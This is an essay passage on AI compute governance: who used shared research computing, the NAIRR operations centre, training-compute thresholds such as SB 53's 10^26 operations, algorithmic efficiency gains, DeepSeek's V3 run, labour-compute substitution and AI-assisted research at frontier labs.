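According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), about 71% of the people who used shared machines in older national computing programmes from 2014 to 2023 worked at the most research-intensive universities. They used roughly three quarters of the computing time, so the average user there used only about a fifth more than the average user elsewhere. These universities' large share came mainly from having more users, though they also employ many of the country's computing researchers. The figures can't show whether the pilot changed anything, because they end before it began.

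Some people may not use free compute because they don't know how. EDUCAUSE's *At the Intersection of AI and High-Performance Computing* reports that many surveyed users of the pilot needed more guidance, didn't know what was available or struggled to set up their work. A few of CSET's respondents had predicted this when they asked for technical staff to help people move to a government system. Without such help, a public resource will favour researchers who already know how to run large jobs, even if others would gain as much from it.

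The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026), but NSF is now making it permanent. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, reports that the pilot had by then reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The new centre will run a single national portal, train users and connect them with computers and data that other organisations supply. The award cannot pay for research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a copy of NSF's call for proposals.

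In his article for The Hill, Musser warned against a NAIRR that simply bought a lot of hardware to repeat industry's work on language models. The operations centre is almost the opposite, and its training and support address some of the doubts that respondents raised in 2022. But its budget is little more than 1% of the $2.6 billion that the task force requested, and it must rely on government agencies, universities and companies for computers. The grants that respondents wanted most have also become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

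## Does the survey weaken the case for governing AI through compute?

CSET's survey only slightly weakens the case for compute governance, which means steering AI development by monitoring, restricting or allocating compute. CSET asked what typical researchers lack, but compute governance depends on the needs of frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Better algorithms have since become a more serious challenge, because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips.

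### Why chips make a useful lever

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the fullest statement of the argument. They begin from the importance of compute to the most capable models, whose general performance improves predictably as developers apply more of it. They then argue that chips are easier to control than anything else that goes into AI:

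- Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from particular users.
- Officials can measure and verify amounts of computing power.
- A small number of companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

Unlike chips, data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could require cloud companies to report large training runs, direct chips towards beneficial work, or require several parties to consent before a risky run.

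The survey has no bearing on the four properties of chips. Musser made a similar point in CSET's recording of the May 2023 event, where he gave three reasons for compute's influence on policy: people believe breakthroughs depend on it, groups have unequal access to it, and hardware is physical. He said the survey addressed only the first two, and accepted that the third might justify giving compute more attention than its effect on progress alone would.

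The survey mostly shows how much compute matters to researchers who are not building the most capable models. Gelles and colleagues grant that large foundation models are highly compute-intensive and that progress towards more general models "is presently constrained by compute", but they add that this affects only a small minority of researchers. A regulator worried about the most capable models is concerned with that minority. The survey also covered only people based in the United States, so it cannot show what limits the Chinese developers whom the export controls target.

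An input also doesn't have to be scarce to be useful for governing AI. Lab A, the invented lab with too few people, had 50,000 GPU-hours but only enough staff to use 10,000. A government could take away four fifths of its compute without preventing any of its experiments, but any deeper cut would reduce its output. If many researchers are in Lab A's position, severe restrictions will still affect them, though mild ones will have little effect. A rule that only requires developers to report their training runs doesn't depend on scarcity.

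CSET's criticism is more convincing as a point about the range of AI work that compute controls can affect. Its event page says compute "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were", partly because many AI applications have to run on limited hardware anyway. Controls on the largest clusters may therefore have little effect on a robotics group or a small image classifier. Sastry and colleagues largely agree. They would exempt small-scale computing and expect specialised military AI to need other approaches.

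Chip controls don't replace talent policy either. Sastry and colleagues, like Musser, think all three parts of the AI triad (algorithms, data and compute) depend on skilled people. Their example is the transformer, the design behind most language models. Its inventors used about as much data and compute as researchers already had.

### The 2023 debate with Hwang and the audience

Musser's second answer to Hwang's objection about the importance of language models was to question how much China valued them. He said that Beijing had moved quickly to regulate their release, and that a manufacturing economy might gain less from them than a service economy would. This was speculation about another government's priorities. Hwang's argument was stronger, because the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI now treat as the frontier are language models with further training.

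An audience member said that export controls can change an industry overnight, while talent policy takes years. Musser conceded that school education is slow but said that immigration could help within a few years. He worried more that politicians would treat compute policy as a substitute for talent policy. When he had told people involved in policymaking that the survey made a case for more attention to immigration, they had replied that they couldn't say that to their boss.

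He also doubted that the moment was a crisis, because he expected language models to pay off mainly through economic automation rather than a decisive military advantage. That reply is less convincing now. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI systems improving themselves. If a developer thinks a six-week delay is worthwhile, the speed of a policy matters a good deal.

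Hwang suggested that the two kinds of policy might be hard to separate, because talented people may move to a country for its computing clusters. Musser agreed, but said this works only if immigration caps are high enough to let them in.

Another question was whether the largest models carry most of the risk. Musser allowed that further scaling might produce worrying, unforeseen capabilities. But his work on the costs of disinformation suggested that propagandists might rather adapt and run a small model themselves than pay for access to GPT-4. Restricting the largest models would not prevent that. Sastry and colleagues list narrow, low-compute models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of compute governance, so the two sides barely differ on this point.

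### The forecast of unaffordable training runs

Musser also argued that compute would soon have to matter less at the frontier, because CSET had forecast in 2022 that a single model would cost as much as a year's US economic output by 2026. The forecast assumed that training compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months while the price of compute halved every two years. At these rates, the cost of the largest training run doubles about every four months, or grows roughly eightfold a year.

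Once the trend broke, Musser expected AI advances to slow down unless researchers found more efficient algorithms or more specialised models.

Training compute did stop doubling every 3.4 months. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) put the growth in the training compute of leading systems at 350 million-fold over 13 years, an average doubling time of about five and a half months. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and doubling that every 3.4 months would have led to more than 10²⁹ by 2026. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

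A rough calculation shows how far this is from the forecast. At the H100 speed that CSET used, 10²⁶ operations take 37 million chip-hours. If the chips reach 40% of that speed in practice and rent for $3 an hour, the run would cost about $280 million, or 0.001% of annual US GDP. A run ten times as large would still cost only 0.01%.

However, AI progress did not slow down. One measure of progress is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text before its developers train it further. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. So developers could keep making progress through better algorithms, the possibility Musser had described.

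But developers still wanted more chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a research group's data collection, shows that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Frontier developers could also expand by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make more chips. CSET may therefore have been early, rather than simply wrong, in expecting a ceiling.

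### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, although compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

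This is awkward for existing law, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models. McCandlish said a threshold at that level can miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so the proposal is not obviously self-serving.

A lower threshold would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, which would shorten that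 time to between seven and ten months.

Smaller training runs are also harder to detect. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 15,000 H100s running at full speed, and more in practice. A data centre that large is hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs a tenth as many chips in the same time. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the very largest may have used more.

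One response is to count all of a company's research compute, not just individual training runs. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest for safety or serving customers. This fits Kaplan's account of where compute matters. But an inspector would then have to know what the chips were used for as well as how many there were, and companies would have a reason to relabel capability research as exempt work. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss research that does make AI more capable.

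### What DeepSeek did with fewer chips

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual example of algorithms making up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that export controls limited DeepSeek's access to high-end chips, yet the final training run for its V3 model took just 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800. At the H100 speed used above, that is under 10²⁵ operations, so V3 would have fallen below even Anthropic's proposed threshold.

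DeepSeek's final run was small only by the standards of frontier models. That run alone used more than five times 500,000 GPU-hours, the threshold for the highest answer in CSET's survey. So few respondents chose that answer that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the one below for part of their analysis. A team with four GPUs, the median in the conference papers that Hao and colleagues studied, would need about 80 years to supply as many hours as DeepSeek's run used. Even an efficient frontier model therefore needs far more compute than a typical researcher has, and a government that controls enough chips can still decide who is able to build one.

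Epoch AI's analysis also suggests that some algorithmic advances help much only at large scale. According to the analysis, the transformer made training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale, while some other improvements of this kind helped little or not at all in small tests. If so, a developer without chips also loses part of the benefit of good ideas.

The size of that part is uncertain, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that it is probably small from one year to the next. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. With only 10²⁵ operations, the new algorithms do as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10²⁵,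 so they are still 2.5 times as efficient, and most of the improvement remains without the extra compute.

In an essay about competition between the United States and China, Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models and attributes the American lead in compute partly to export controls. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies these controls hold back, so its view deserves somewhat less weight. DeepSeek's result doesn't refute the claim about compute, because a developer can do well with few chips and still do better with more.

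### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Whether chip controls hold back a country with plenty of talent depends on how easily researchers can substitute for chips, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, as in the invented labs. Above one, enough of either can make up for any shortage of the other. Between zero and one, extra researchers help less and less as output approaches a limit set by the supply of chips.

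A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *L* is research labour, *C* is compute, both start at 1 and both count equally, then

output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

The table keeps compute fixed and increases only the labour. The rows for zero and one use the values that the formula approaches there.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
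|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is 0.5, a country with a hundred times the research labour and the same chips would get only twice the output. If the elasticity is 2, the country would get thirty times the output, and export controls on chips would be a poor way to hold it back. CSET's survey cannot distinguish these cases, because it asked researchers what they lacked, not how well they could replace it.

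Evidence from the frontier suggests that substitution of labour for compute is limited, at least in the short run. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, estimates that AI tools have made engineering work at a leading developer 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. It gives several reasons for the difference: engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need compute, and progress also comes from larger training runs and more data. These are one observer's estimates of a modest speed-up, so they are weak evidence of what a hundredfold increase in labour would do.

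*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures AI progress by METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a person. The time horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute would slow progress both directly and by slowing improvements in algorithms. But the model assumes that better software alone could not keep progress accelerating. And because the time horizon and compute rose together, the historical record can't show how far one would have risen without the other.

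### Research labour that runs on chips

The survey treated hiring a researcher and buying compute as different purchases, but that distinction is starting to weaken at frontier developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is doubtful, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

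METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check the reasoning.

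Lab A, with its ten people and 40,000 idle GPU-hours, would go from being short of people to being mainly short of compute if an AI agent could do a researcher-month of work for 1,000 GPU-hours. Each extra experiment would then take 2,000 GPU-hours, half for the agent and half for the experiment itself, so the lab could run 20 more before using up its existing compute. Doubling its staff would then add five experiments, while doubling its compute would add 25.

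Under these conditions, a respondent who would spend a doubled budget on "hiring more programmers or engineers" might get the same work done by renting chips. Export controls would also have a greater effect, because a country that lacked chips would lose research labour as well as training runs. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an extreme scenario from Anthropic in which AI systems fully design their successors and only compute limits the pace.

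People still limit how fast the work goes. Human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic compared this to Amdahl's law, a computer engineering rule that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If review takes a tenth of the original time and stays at human speed, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly.
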